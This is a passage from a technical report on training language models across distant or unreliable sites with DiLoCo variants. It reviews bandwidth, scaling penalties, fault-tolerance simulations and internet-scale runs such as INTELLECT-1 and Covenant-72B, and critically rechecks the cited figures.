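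In simulations by Douillard and colleagues, Streaming DiLoCo kept the chips computing 95% of the time with 1 to 5 Gbps between sites, for models of 1 to 100 billion weights. Data parallelism needed 100 to 300 Gbps for the same utilization. The simulations did not include the links inside each site. Douillard and colleagues also trained models with up to 4 billion weights and report about the same quality as with data parallelism, but these runs had only two replicas, which is the easiest case.

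DiLoCo also needs more memory. Each replica has to store the starting weights and the outer momentum, which adds two thirds to the memory used by the weights and inner optimizer. Streaming DiLoCo can keep most of this extra data in ordinary computer memory and load one fragment at a time, so a 100-billion-weight model needs only about 2% more of the chips' own memory.

All replicas still have to reach the same point at about the same time. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) presents an asynchronous version, Decoupled DiLoCo, that relaxes this requirement.

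### Compressing the updates

Sending 4-bit numbers is a form of quantization, storing each number less precisely. In Streaming DiLoCo, one bit holds the sign and three hold the exponent, so every change becomes one of a few powers of two, with a plus or minus sign. Douillard and colleagues found no evidence that this made the models worse.

Sparsification sends only some of the numbers. These may be the largest ones or a random selection, according to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025).

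Both methods discard information, but a technique called error feedback can recover much of it. Suppose a site sends only changes of at least 1, and one weight changes by 0.4 in every round. Without error feedback, the site would never send this change. With error feedback, it stores the unsent part and adds it to the next round's change. The total grows from 0.4 to 0.8 to 1.2, and the site sends all of it in the third round.

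In *Distributed Low-Communication Training with Decoupled Momentum Optimization*, Nedelkoski, Acker and colleagues (2025) combined DiLoCo with a method of this kind. Each replica breaks its momentum down into frequency components, much as image compression does with a picture, then sends the strongest ones and lets the rest accumulate. They report up to 16 times less communication than ordinary DiLoCo, with 2.5% higher perplexity, but their detailed results are more mixed. With two replicas, the method sent 14 times less data and perplexity was 0.4% higher. With four, it sent only eight times less and perplexity was 6.5% higher. The language model had just three layers, so it is hard to know how the method would perform with a large one.

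Epoch AI is optimistic that developers could combine these techniques to train much larger models over slow connections. But it cautions that many of the techniques are still untested at scale or together, and that some will probably fail.

### Does DiLoCo work for larger models?

*Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (Charles, Teston and colleagues, 2025) is the most thorough study of this question. They trained models of seven sizes, from 35 million to 2.4 billion weights, with data parallelism and with DiLoCo using one, two, four or eight replicas that synchronized every 30 steps. For each combination, they searched for the best learning rates and batch size, so that neither method would lose because of poor settings. They then trained models of 4 and 10 billion weights with settings predicted from the smaller models.

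All models had 20 tokens of text per weight, and the replicas divided each batch among themselves. A DiLoCo run therefore used the same amount of text and computing as the data-parallel run at the same size, however many replicas it had. The table gives the difference in loss between the two methods, where a plus sign means that DiLoCo did worse:

| Weights | 1 replica | 2 replicas | 4 replicas | 8 replicas |
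|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35 million | −0.1% | +0.7% | +2.0% | +3.9% |
| 335 million | −0.3% | +0.1% | +0.9% | +2.0% |
| 1.3 billion | −0.4% | +0.2% | +0.5% | +1.3% |
| 2.4 billion | −0.4% | −0.1% | +0.3% | +1.1% |
| 4 billion | −0.2% | −0.2% | +0.3% | not tested |
| 10 billion | −0.2% | −0.2% | +0.3% | not tested |

The penalty shrinks as models grow, up to 2.4 billion weights. It falls from 3.9% to 1.1% with eight replicas, and with two replicas DiLoCo ends up performing slightly better than data parallelism. Charles and colleagues conclude that DiLoCo scales better than data parallelism.

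The two largest models support this less clearly. With four replicas, the penalty is about 0.3% at 2.4, 4 and 10 billion weights. (The paper prints 0.18% for 4 billion, but the losses it reports, 2.230 and 2.224, give 0.27%.) According to the curves fitted to the smaller models, DiLoCo with four replicas should have had a lower loss than data parallelism at 10 billion weights. The penalty may have stopped shrinking as models grow, or the predicted settings may have suited data parallelism better. Unfortunately, there is no run with eight replicas at these sizes.

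The column for one replica shows that DiLoCo beat data parallelism at every size even without multiple replicas. A single replica differs from ordinary training only in the momentum step it takes every 30 steps, so part of DiLoCo's score comes from a better optimizer, which a developer with one large site could also use. Compared with the single replica, eight replicas did 1.5% worse at 2.4 billion weights, rather than the 1.1% measured against data parallelism. Two replicas did about 0.3% worse at that size and showed no measurable difference at 10 billion.

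Charles and colleagues also varied the interval between synchronizations from 1 to 300 steps. Synchronizing at every step was worst, probably because the outer momentum doesn't suit such short rounds. Above one step, the loss rose slowly with the interval, and more slowly for larger models. With at most four replicas, the results also held when they used 16 times as much text per weight.

DiLoCo also works well with larger batches. At 10 billion weights, the best batch size for four replicas is four to five times the best batch size for data parallelism, according to the fitted curves. This would let a developer use more chips at once and finish in fewer steps. In simulations with lines of 10, 100 and 400 Gbps, DiLoCo was faster than data parallelism in almost every case, even over the fastest line.

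A further simulation estimates the bandwidth that much larger models would need. To keep the chips computing 95% of the time, data parallelism would need about 324 Gbps between sites for Llama 3.1 405B, while DiLoCo would need 34 Gbps with *H* = 100 and 13 Gbps with *H* = 300. For DeepSeek-V3, the figures are 687, 72 and 28 Gbps. The saving at *H* = 100 is about tenfold rather than a hundredfold, apparently because DiLoCo replicas stop for each exchange, while data parallelism sends gradients during computation. These simulations cover only speed. Charles and colleagues trained no mixture-of-experts models, so their study doesn't show how well DiLoCo trains them.

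### The cost of more replicas

A 1% difference in loss matters because loss falls very slowly as computing increases. On Charles and colleagues' curve for data parallelism, loss falls with about the 0.095th power of model size. The amount of text grows along with the model, so loss falls with about the 0.048th power of computing. At that rate, a developer needs about 25% more computing to make up for a penalty of 1.1%, and more than twice the computing to make up for one of 3.9%.

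Epoch AI concludes from the same data that going from one replica to eight is like cutting compute by a factor of 1.5. This matches the study's result for the 550-million-weight model when the baseline is single-replica DiLoCo. At 2.4 billion weights, the factor is about 1.35.

Epoch AI then extends the figure "naively" to 10,000 replicas by assuming that every eightfold increase in replicas multiplies the penalty by 1.5. Since 10,000 is about 8^4.4, the total penalty is 1.5^4.4, or a factor of about 6. By the same rule, the penalty for the alliance's twenty sites would be a factor of about 1.8. They could then train roughly as good a model as eleven perfectly connected sites, which is still far better than any single site could do.

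The penalty thus shrinks with model size and grows with the number of replicas, and a large dispersed run would have both a big model and many replicas. Charles and colleagues tested at most eight. Horoi, Thérien and colleagues (2026), in *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?*, went up to 128, though with small models. The table shows how much higher the loss was than with data parallelism, for DiLoCo and for their own variant, IsoLoCo:

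| Replicas | DiLoCo, 178 million weights | IsoLoCo, 178 million | DiLoCo, 512 million | IsoLoCo, 512 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | +2.4% | +0.3% | +1.6% | −0.9% |
| 16 | +4.3% | +1.7% | +2.8% | −0.2% |
| 32 | +6.8% | +3.9% | +5.1% | +1.6% |
| 64 | +10.9% | +6.3% | +8.7% | +3.2% |
| 128 | +16.5% | +9.7% | not tested | not tested |

For DiLoCo, the penalty increases with each doubling. Epoch AI's rule uses a constant penalty per doubling, so it is much too optimistic for models of this size.

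On the other hand, Horoi and colleagues kept the total batch at about 524,000 tokens for the smaller model. With 128 replicas, each processed only about 4,000 tokens per step, so its gradients were very noisy. *High dimensional theory of two-phase optimizers* (2026) shows for a simplified version of DiLoCo that several replicas generate more noise than one at the same total batch size. Charles and colleagues found that the best total batch size grows with the number of replicas and is about twice as large for eight replicas as for one. The penalties in the table would probably have been smaller if the total batch had grown with the number of replicas. How large they would be for a model with hundreds of billions of weights is unknown.

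An alliance could avoid much of the problem by having fewer replicas. If it grouped its twenty sites into four clusters with very fast lines inside each, every cluster could act as one replica. At the 0.3% penalty for four replicas, this would need only about 6% more computing than data parallelism. But the sites in a cluster would have to synchronize at every step, which requires expensive lines.

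### Why averaging loses quality

Horoi and colleagues blame the way DiLoCo combines the replicas' work. While they train alone, the replicas change the same weights in different ways, and some of these changes conflict when DiLoCo averages them. The same conflicts occur when developers merge separately fine-tuned models, and they get worse with more models and longer separate training.

IsoLoCo uses a technique from model merging. The average change to a weight matrix consists of many independent directions, each with its own strength (its singular value). IsoLoCo sets all the strengths to their mean before it applies the outer momentum. Horoi and colleagues got nearly all of the benefit by weakening only the strongest directions, so the main problem with plain averaging seems to be that a few directions dominate the result.

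At 512 million weights, IsoLoCo with 16 replicas still did slightly better than data parallelism. As with DiLoCo, though, part of the gain comes from a better optimizer. IsoLoCo did even better with a single replica, and its loss with 16 replicas was 1.5% higher than with one. At 1 billion weights and eight replicas, IsoLoCo's loss was 1.2% lower than DiLoCo's.

IsoLoCo's advantage also shrinks when the replicas synchronize less often. With eight replicas and 178 million weights, its loss was 2.1% below DiLoCo's at *H* = 30 but only 0.6% below at *H* = 240. Sites with slow connections need long intervals, so they would benefit least from IsoLoCo.

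Another remedy is to replace the usual inner optimizer, AdamW, with the newer Muon, which evens out the strengths of each update's directions at every inner step. Muon worked about as well as IsoLoCo with eight replicas. With 32 or more, combining Muon and IsoLoCo gave the lowest loss of all the methods Horoi and colleagues tried.

### Long intervals

Researchers disagree about how well large models tolerate long intervals between synchronizations. In *Factored Gossip DiLoCo*, Hewa Koneputugodage, Ajanthan and colleagues (2026) at Pluralis Research, which works on internet training, trained models with eight replicas. Raising *H* from 100 to 1,000 hardly affected a model with 160 million weights but clearly harmed larger ones. A model with 1.5 billion weights, trained on 10 billion tokens, reached a perplexity of 18.65 at *H* = 100, 22.67 at *H* = 500 and 28.17 at *H* = 1,000, compared with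 17.53 for data parallelism. Charles and colleagues had found that longer intervals harmed larger models less, but they tested intervals of only up to 300 steps.

The short training run probably explains much of the difference. In batches of about 524,000 tokens, 10 billion tokens make roughly 19,000 steps. At *H* = 1,000, the replicas synchronized only about 19 times, so the outer optimizer made only about 19 updates. Hewa Koneputugodage and colleagues also used the same outer learning rate throughout, whereas Charles and colleagues found that the best rate rises with *H*. The two studies agree quite well at *H* = 100. After 30 billion tokens, DiLoCo's perplexity of 15.52 against 14.85 corresponds to a 1.6% higher loss, close to the 1.3% that Charles and colleagues measured for eight replicas at 1.3 billion weights.

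Long intervals would matter less if the replicas didn't have to wait for each exchange. In Factored Gossip DiLoCo, each replica applies the outer step to its own changes and starts the next round immediately, while all the replicas' weights are averaged in the background. In a simulation with 200-megabit-per-second connections, the chips computed 100% of the time instead of 53%, and training on a trillion tokens would take about 16 weeks instead of 29. Perplexity after 30 billion tokens rose from 15.52 to 15.91. When each replica also paused to average its latest changes with one random partner, perplexity was 15.60, but the chips were busy only 66% of the time.

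### The nanochat study

Nearly all these experiments measure how well a model predicts text at the end of pre-training, but developers then train the model further to hold conversations and follow instructions. In *What happens when nanochat meets DiLoCo?*, Acker, Becker and colleagues (2025) tested whether DiLoCo causes problems at that later stage. They used nanochat, a small open-source program for all the steps of building a chatbot, to train a model of about 550 million weights with eight replicas. The replicas synchronized every 100 steps in pre-training and every 30 steps afterwards.

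After pre-training, the DiLoCo model did moderately worse than the data-parallel model on a set of standard tests (0.179 versus 0.207). After the later stages, the gap was much larger. On ARC-Easy, a school science test, the data-parallel model got 44% right and the DiLoCo model 24%. On MMLU, a general-knowledge test with four options per question, the data-parallel model got 33% and the DiLoCo model 25%, which is the score expected from guessing.

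Acker and colleagues also took the model they had pre-trained with DiLoCo and used data parallelism for all the later stages. This did not help, and the model scored 25% on both tests. They conclude that DiLoCo had damaged the model's internal representations in a way that later training could not repair. If this were generally true, a low loss in pre-training would no longer mean that the model was useful, which would be a serious problem.

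However, the cause may well be something specific to this run. Its loss after pre-training was 0.15 to 0.20 higher than with data parallelism, while Charles and colleagues found a gap of only 0.045 for the same model size and number of replicas. The longer interval can't easily explain the larger gap, since lengthening it from 30 steps to 240 raised DiLoCo's loss by only 0.06 in Horoi and colleagues' experiments. Acker and colleagues took their settings from the scaling-law study without retuning them, although nanochat uses different text and a different mix of inner optimizers.

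The study also lacks an important control: a data-parallel model stopped early, at the same higher loss as the DiLoCo model. That model might have done just as badly in the later stages, in which case the cause would be the high loss and not DiLoCo itself. A larger model provides some evidence against a general collapse. Epoch AI estimates that INTELLECT-1, a 10-billion-weight model trained over the internet with DiLoCo, is about as capable as a conventional model from the same period that used a similar amount of computing.

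## Experiments with sites that fail, lag or join late

Most of the methods described so far need every replica to reach each exchange on time, so one slow site delays all the others. If one of the alliance's twenty sites loses power, the other nineteen have to stop at the next synchronization, and a site that becomes free in the third week can't easily join. A crisis would probably cause all three problems at once.

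### Why large clusters keep stopping

A single chip rarely fails, but a large cluster has a great many of them. If chips fail independently, the average time between failures is

*time between failures in the cluster = time between failures of one chip / number of chips*

A year has about 31.5 million seconds, so if each chip fails once a year, 1.2 million chips have a failure about every 26 seconds. The alliance's 200,000 chips have one every 2.6 minutes.

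In lock-step training, one failure stops all the chips, because every step needs gradients from every replica. The operators have to replace the broken machine, load the last checkpoint (a saved copy of the run's state) and restart. Salpekar, Varma and colleagues (2026), in *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs*, describe how much training time Meta loses to these failures. A job with about 32,000 GPUs spent 95 to 97% of its time training. With 100,000 GPUs, they expect a failure every 18 minutes and a restart of about 10 minutes, which leaves 44% of the time for training. Restarts get slower as clusters grow, partly because the GPUs have to set up their connections again, which took 17 seconds with 16,000 GPUs and about 200 seconds with 98,000.

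The 18-minute figure may be pessimistic. The 32,000-GPU job had 2.3 interruptions per day for every 1,000 servers. If each server held the usual eight GPUs, the same rate would mean an interruption every 50 minutes at 100,000 GPUs, and a 10-minute restart would leave 80% of the time for training. Epoch AI's *Hardware failures won't limit AI scaling* estimates that checkpoints and recovery took only about 2.1% of the training time of Llama 3.1 405B, which was trained on a much smaller cluster.

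Salpekar and colleagues propose restarting only the replica that contains the failed GPU while the others continue. They tested this once at full scale, with twelve replicas on 98,000 GPUs in four nearby buildings. Losing and restoring one replica stalled the whole run for about 3 minutes instead of 10. They calculate that this would raise the share of time spent training from 44% to 80%. But the replicas still exchange gradients at every step, so the method needs the fast links of a single campus.

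### How Decoupled DiLoCo works

In April 2026, researchers at Google DeepMind and Google Research published a method for sites with slower links, Decoupled DiLoCo. As *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* explains, it keeps the fragments of Streaming DiLoCo but drops the shared timetable. The team calls each replica a learner. They divide the model into 24 fragments and synchronize a different one at every step:

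1. Each learner trains on its own share of the data without waiting for the others. After every step, it reports how many steps it has taken and how many tokens it has processed since it last received each fragment.
2. A central synchronizer holds the shared copy of the weights. It runs on ordinary processors (CPUs), since it only does simple arithmetic. When a fragment is due, it waits until a minimum number of learners, the quorum, have reported. In most of the experiments, one learner was enough.
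3. The synchronizer then waits a little longer, for a period called the grace window, so that more learners can take part.
4. It collects the fragment from the learners that reported in time and combines their changes. Learners that processed more tokens count for more, and missing learners count for nothing.
5. It applies the outer optimizer and sends the new fragment to all learners. Each learner overwrites its own version and continues.

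The grace window uses spare time to wait for slower learners. The learners keep training during an exchange, which can take up to two steps without delaying them, or eight seconds if each step takes four. If the quorum takes one second and the exchange four, three seconds are left, and the synchronizer can use part of them for the grace window.

A learner's weight in the average is

*tokens × (tokens / steps)*

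A learner that has lost half its chips and processes half as much text per step gets a quarter of the weight of a full-size learner that takes the same number of steps. A learner that takes half as many full-size steps gets half the weight. The team gives text more weight when a learner processed it in fewer, larger steps, presumably because gradients from larger batches are less noisy.

Plain averaging also shrinks the updates. The learners' updates are almost at right angles to one another, so the average of eight is only about a third as long as each one. The team therefore averages the lengths and directions separately for most of the model. With 16 learners, this raised a small model's average score on text benchmarks from 52.7 to 54.5 and on vision benchmarks from 28.2 to 33.6.

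### Simulated failures

The team trained on only about a thousand chips but simulated clusters of up to 2.4 million. For the larger clusters, they generated artificial failure schedules, assuming one failure per chip per year, and calculated goodput, the share of machine time spent on useful training steps. The table compares Decoupled DiLoCo with two kinds of data parallelism. The elastic kind can continue with fewer chips after a failure, but all of them must first pause for tens of seconds while the system reconfigures.

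| Method | 150,000 chips | 300,000 | 600,000 | 1.2 million | 2.4 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data parallelism, not elastic | 72% | 57% | 38% | 27% | 18% |
| Data parallelism, elastic | 88% | 80% | 69% | 58% | 40% |
| Decoupled DiLoCo, 2 learners | 94% | 88% | 80% | 70% | 54% |
| Decoupled DiLoCo, 8 learners | 98% | 96% | 94% | 88% | 80% |
| Decoupled DiLoCo, 16 learners | 99% | 98% | 96% | 93% | 86% |

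A cluster of 1.2 million chips split among eight learners has the same goodput as an elastic cluster of 150,000 chips, because each learner has 150,000 chips and a failure interrupts only that learner. At least one learner was training practically all the time.

Google's announcement, *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026), compares the 88% with the 27% for data parallelism without elasticity. The 58% with elasticity is a fairer baseline, since Google's production training already uses elasticity. Against it, Decoupled DiLoCo would finish the same amount of training in about two thirds of the time.

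The team chose the failure rate arbitrarily and calls it aggressive. Meta's estimate of one failure every 18 minutes among 100,000 GPUs implies that each GPU fails once every 3.4 years. At that rate, 1.2 million chips would fail about as often as 350,000 do in the simulation. With 350,000 simulated chips, elastic data parallelism has a goodput of nearly 80%, and eight learners have about 96%. The alliance has 200,000 chips, so even at Google's simulated failure rate, its goodput would be only 10 to 16 percentage points higher than with elastic data parallelism. For a group of this size, coping with slow or temporary sites probably matters more than protection against broken chips.

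The simulated chips also fail independently, whereas a power cut or cyberattack could disable a whole site. Decoupled DiLoCo can continue without one learner, but it needs the synchronizer, which has one part per learner. The design relies on each part to keep running when its learner fails. That assumption is reasonable when a chip breaks, but a power cut at a site would also stop any part of the synchronizer housed there.

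The bandwidth figures also come from simulations. For a model with 5 billion weights trained across eight data centers with one-second steps, data parallelism would need 198 Gbps to keep the chips computing 95% of the time. Decoupled DiLoCo would need 3.3 Gbps, or 0.84 Gbps with 4-bit updates. If the requirement grows in proportion to the number of weights and falls in proportion to the length of a step, a 100-billion-weight model with four-second steps would need about 4 Gbps with 4-bit updates. When the team trained a small model to test compression, cutting the updates from 16 to 4 bits raised its loss by only 0.09%, but cutting them to 2 bits raised it by 32%.

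### The quality of the trained models

For the quality comparisons, the team trained real models with eight learners. These are the average benchmark scores without any failures:

| Weights | Text, data parallelism | Text, Decoupled DiLoCo | Vision, data parallelism | Vision, Decoupled DiLoCo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | 55.1 | 54.4 | 38.2 | 37.6 |
| 5 billion | 62.5 | 62.8 | 49.3 | 47.2 |
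| 9 billion | 67.8 | 68.0 | 56.2 | 55.3 |

The text scores are practically equal. The vision scores are lower at all three sizes, by 0.6 to 2.1 points, so there may be a small penalty.

The team then trained models on the artificial failure schedules. Whenever a simulated chip failed, they reduced the batch by as much as the larger cluster would have lost. A 5-billion-weight model trained on a trillion tokens with the failures of 1.2 million chips scored 69.8 on text and 58.6 on vision, compared with 70.1 and 58.7 for data parallelism without failures. A mixture-of-experts model with 2.8 billion active weights also roughly matched its data-parallel counterpart. Frequent failures therefore seem to harm a model of this size very little. PyTorch's *Fault Tolerant Llama* describes a test of a different method on real GPUs, in which a model kept training without checkpoints through about 2,000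 deliberate failures, roughly one every 15 seconds.

The nanochat study had suggested that DiLoCo might damage a model in ways that only show up in later training. The Google team put three of its 5-billion-weight models through the same further training and found no drop to guessing level like the one in the nanochat study. Compared with the data-parallel model, the model trained with Decoupled DiLoCo without failures scored lower on general knowledge (18.6 versus 21.4), higher on mathematics (35.4 versus 23.8), and slightly higher on coding and multilingual knowledge. The model trained with failures scored 28.7 on mathematics. Because the differences are large and go in both directions, they probably reflect chance as much as the training method.

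### A run across four regions

The team also trained a model with 12 billion weights at real sites across the United States, with three learners in the West, two in the South, two on the Great Plains and one in the Midwest. Douillard says that the connections between regions carried 2 to 5 Gbps, and that existing internet connections between data centers can provide this without new infrastructure.

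The run was about as fast as one with all eight learners in the same data center. This is plausible because one of 24 equal fragments of the gradients would take 1.6 to 4 seconds to send at these speeds, compared with 38 to 96 seconds for the full set, which is 192 gigabits for 12 billion weights. In the run itself, the exchanges reliably finished within one training step, so they caused no delay.

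Douillard reports that this was more than 20 times faster than conventional synchronization. The technical paper puts the figure at more than 10 to 20 times and calls the comparison "somewhat contrived". The team made no effort to provide more than the minimum bandwidth, while anyone planning a large data-parallel run would reserve much more. The run shows that Decoupled DiLoCo works over ordinary long-distance lines, but it provides little evidence of how the method compares with a well-prepared multi-site run. The paper gives no benchmark scores for the 12-billion-weight model, so the only evidence on quality comes from the other experiments.

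### Borrowing machines for part of a run

Another experiment resembles what an alliance might do in a crisis, using some sites throughout and others only for a while. The team trained a 2-billion-weight model on 128 billion tokens with four permanent learners. Up to twelve more joined and left in a pattern meant to resemble machines that are free at night. Every run used the same total computing, and the extra learners were available for half of it.

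Even unlimited help can't reduce the training time below 0.5 of the original, because the permanent learners have to do half of the work alone. With twelve extra learners, the other half goes four times as fast, so the ideal time is 0.5 + 0.5/4, or 0.625. The table shows the reported training times relative to a run without extra learners:

| Extra learners | Ideal | Decoupled DiLoCo | Data parallelism |
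|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (25% of the base) | 0.900 | 0.90 | 1.07 |
| 2 (50%) | 0.833 | 0.83 | 1.09 |
| 4 (100%) | 0.750 | 0.75 | 1.02 |
| 12 (300%) | 0.625 | 0.62 | 0.80 |

With data parallelism, borrowing one, two or four learners made the run slower. All the learners had to wait while the borrowed ones received a copy of the model, and each gradient exchange then took longer because it included distant machines.

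The times for Decoupled DiLoCo match the ideal almost exactly in all four cases, which suggests that the team calculated them by assuming that joining takes no time, rather than measuring them. The quality results come from real training and are encouraging. With twelve extra learners, the average scores were 60.7 on text and 46.1 on vision, compared with 60.6 and 46.2 without any. The loss was 0.23% higher. Making up for that would take about 5% more computing if loss falls with computing as it did in the scaling study described earlier.

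For the alliance, these figures would mean that four sites could finish a job that would take them 100 days alone in about 62 days if twelve others helped with half of the work. The twelve would be needed for only about 12 of those days, because the work goes much faster while they are present. If they were available half of the time instead, the job would ideally take 40 days.

A learner that has missed only a few steps catches up through the normal updates, since it receives every fragment within 24 steps. A learner that is new or has been away for long first needs a full copy of the weights and the inner optimizer's data, which together contain three times as many numbers as the model has weights. It requests this copy from a healthy learner, stores the updates that arrive in the meantime, and applies them once the copy is complete. The other learners can keep training if this takes no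 more than 24 steps.

For a 100-billion-weight model, the copy would be about 4.8 terabits at 16 bits per number. With four-second steps, it would have to arrive within 96 seconds, which requires a 50 Gbps line, about twelve times the bandwidth the site would later need for 4-bit updates. An alliance with slower lines could probably avoid this problem by sending each reserve site a recent copy in advance and giving it more time to catch up, but the team did not test this.

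Borrowed sites may also have older chips. In an experiment with two generations of Google's TPUs, the chips were busy 84% of the time when the synchronizer waited for all eight learners. With a quorum of one and a grace window, they were busy 100% of the time, and quality was about the same. Without the grace window, the average vision score fell from about 37 to 26, apparently because the synchronizer often merged only one learner's work at a time.

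### Very late updates and separate owners

Decoupled DiLoCo normally combines work that is at most a few steps out of date. Updates from a poorly connected site could be much older, and the outer optimizer may then cause problems. *Cosine-Gated Adam-Decay* (Shah and Sun, 2026) applied updates to a 1-billion-weight model eight rounds late, using the same kind of outer optimizer as Decoupled DiLoCo. The loss rose to 241, far above the 10.8 expected from random guessing, because momentum kept pushing the weights in outdated directions. Without momentum and with a lower learning rate, the loss was 7.6.

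Shah and Sun simulated the delays on a single chip rather than replicating Google's work. Their dataset had only 30 million tokens, so even without delays the model learned very little, with a loss of 9.7. The delays were also far longer than Decoupled DiLoCo allows. But *HeLoCo* (2026) also finds that outdated updates from slow workers can make asynchronous DiLoCo worse than the synchronous version. Its method corrects the parts of a late update that conflict with the model's current direction, which lowered the loss by up to 7.5% compared with the uncorrected method. An alliance would probably do best to discard very late updates or correct them in this way.

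Google owned all the sites in its experiments and could trust them with the model. In an alliance, every learner would have a complete copy of the weights, and the members would have to agree on who runs the synchronizer. Two other methods also give every participant a copy of the model but need no central synchronizer. In *Unifying Local Communications and Local Updates for LLM Pretraining* (2026), workers exchange updates with a few others at a time, so a failure or delay affects only those nearby, and workers with slow connections can take fewer steps between exchanges. Hewa Koneputugodage and colleagues intended their method, which averages weights in the background, for collaborators under separate administration. A missed exchange in their system makes the replicas differ somewhat more but doesn't stop the round.

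No one yet knows how well any of this would work for a frontier model. DeepSeek-V3 has more than 50 times as many weights as the model in the four-region run. The Google team argues that size should help, since Decoupled DiLoCo compares better with data parallelism as models and training runs grow. But in *Google Explores Distributed AI Training* (2026), the trade journalist Rich Miller expects the method to supplement the massive clusters used for frontier training, not replace them.

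No outside group appears to have replicated the main results yet. One obstacle is that Decoupled DiLoCo runs on Pathways, Google's own system for coordinating work across many chips. An alliance with NVIDIA hardware would probably have to rebuild much of the software. The alliance would be wise to do this, and to rehearse the loss and return of whole sites, before it urgently needs to train a model.

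## Training runs over the internet and between institutions

Several groups have completed training runs over the internet since 2024. These runs are tiny by the standards of frontier developers, but they are the best evidence of what happens when replicas belong to people who don't work for the same company.

### INTELLECT-1

The company Prime Intellect organized the first large run of this kind in October and November 2024. *INTELLECT-1 Technical Report* (Jaghouar, Ong and colleagues, 2024) describes how 30 companies and individuals lent servers in North America, Europe and Asia, each with eight H100s. Up to 14 servers ran at a time, and in 42 days they trained a model of 10 billion weights on a trillion tokens.

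Each server held one replica of the model and trained alone for 100 steps, which took about 38 minutes. The servers then exchanged 8-bit updates over connections of 0.5 to 4 Gbps. With servers only in the United States, the exchange took a median of 103 seconds, and the GPUs spent 96% of their time computing. Adding servers in Europe raised the median to 382 seconds and lowered the computing share to 86%. Adding servers in Asia as well raised the median to 469 seconds and lowered the share to 83%.

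The connections were unreliable, and a fast one could suddenly slow down for no apparent reason. The software therefore kept measuring the bandwidth between servers and rearranged the ring so that its slowest link was as fast as possible. When new servers joined while the others kept training, the loss briefly rose, so the team paused the whole run for the 30 to 60 minutes that a new server needed to download the model. This was tolerable because servers only joined every few days.

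Once, four of twelve servers dropped out at the same time, which disrupted the training enough that the team went back to a checkpoint. This matters for an alliance because a crisis could easily cut off a third of its sites at once.

INTELLECT-1's quality was acceptable but not impressive. Meta's LLaMA-7B and LLaMA-13B, from 2023, were also trained on a trillion tokens, and INTELLECT-1 used more compute than the first and less than the second. It scored 37.5 on MMLU, compared with 35.1 for LLaMA-7B and 46.9 for LLaMA-13B. On HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning, it scored 72.3, below both LLaMA models (78.2 and 81.1). Since it also had newer, more carefully filtered training text, it probably got less out of its compute than a conventional run would have, but the comparison can't show how much of this was due to infrequent synchronization.

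### Covenant-72B

*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a later run that trained a model of 72.7 billion weights on about 1.1 trillion tokens. This took about 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, eight times as much as INTELLECT-1, by the usual estimate of six FLOP per weight per token. Anyone with a server of eight NVIDIA B200 GPUs could join without approval. At least 70 participants contributed over the whole run, with an average of 17 and a maximum of 20 per round. The run had about 6,190 rounds of 21 minutes, so it must have lasted about three months.

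In each round, a participant trained for 30 steps, which took 20 minutes, and then sent a compressed update. From every block of 4,096 numbers, it sent only the 64 largest, using 2 bits for each value and 12 bits for its position. This reduced each block from 131,072 bits to 896, a factor of 146. The participant kept the rest for later rounds, a technique called error feedback. The exchange took 70 seconds on average, so the GPUs were computing about 94.5% of the time.

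The reported link speeds don't seem to fit this, however. Lidin and colleagues give limits of 500 megabits per second for downloads and 110 for uploads. A compressed update for the whole model is about 2 GB, and each participant has to download up to 19 of them. Downloading 19 updates at 500 megabits per second would take ten minutes, and the GPUs would compute at most two thirds of the time. The 70 seconds would be plausible if the limits were in megabytes per second, or if they applied to each of the eight GPUs separately. In either case a server could download at about 4 Gbps, as fast as the best links in INTELLECT-1.

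A program called the validator checked for useless or copied work in every round:

1. Participants upload their updates to online storage that everyone can read.
2. The validator applies a sample of the updates to the model and measures how much each one lowers the loss on a small amount of text.
3. It compares the improvement on text that it had assigned to the participant with the improvement on other text. If the update helps more with the other text, the participant gets a negative score, because it probably didn't train on its own share.
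4. The validator selects up to 20 of the best-scoring updates. Everyone downloads these, scales them so that no single update can dominate, and applies the average.

A blockchain called Bittensor handles the rewards. On average, 24.4 participants submitted updates and the run used those from 16.9, so about 30% of the work was wasted. Some of this surplus was deliberate, so that a spare participant could immediately replace one that left. An alliance that vets its members could avoid much of this waste. It might also want to avoid relying on one company, since Covenant-72B depended on Cloudflare's storage service to exchange updates.

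Lidin and colleagues compare the model with two that developers trained in ordinary data centers, K2-65B from the LLM360 project and Meta's LLaMA-2-70B. None of the models saw any worked examples before these tests:

| | Covenant-72B | K2-65B | LLaMA-2-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute (FLOP) | 4.8 × 10^23 | 5.5 × 10^23 | 8.4 × 10^23 |
| ARC-Challenge | 56.8 | 53.8 | 57.4 |
| ARC-Easy | 80.9 | 76.0 | 79.6 |
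| PIQA | 81.6 | 82.5 | 82.6 |
| OpenBookQA | 44.0 | 48.0 | 49.4 |
| HellaSwag | 80.6 | 82.9 | 84.3 |
| WinoGrande | 75.9 | 76.4 | 80.4 |
| MMLU | 67.1 | 65.5 | 65.6 |
| Average | 69.6 | 69.3 | 71.3 |

Covenant-72B matches K2-65B with slightly less compute. This is a very good result for a run with many strangers, and it shows no sign of the collapse in the nanochat study. But Lidin and colleagues note that the comparisons are "not fully controlled", and the lead on MMLU needs particular care because the score was only 62.5 before a short final phase on better text, more than a quarter of which was instructions. Templar's *checkpoint one*, a progress report from the middle of the run, also had the model slightly behind K2-65B on MMLU at a similar stage. It adds that the system couldn't count tokens exactly, so the compute figure is approximate.

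The models in the comparison are also old. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, writes that people would have enjoyed using Covenant-72B in 2023 or 2024 but that it is "a bit old fashioned in 2026" (Clark, in *ImportAI 449*). A conventional developer in 2026 would probably have got a better model from the same compute.

A completed training run does not guarantee a useful model. The company Nous Research trained Consilience, a model with 40 billion weights, on about 1.2 trillion tokens over the internet. In Lidin and colleagues' tests, it scored 24.2 on MMLU, no better than guessing, and did worse than LLaMA-2-7B on all seven tests, although its training used more than three times as much compute. It is unclear whether the communication method, the training text or something else caused the poor results. Nous Research's *The Next Phase of Psyche* presents the run mainly as proof that training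 at this size over the internet is possible, and says the company will now concentrate on performance.

### DiLoCoX-107B

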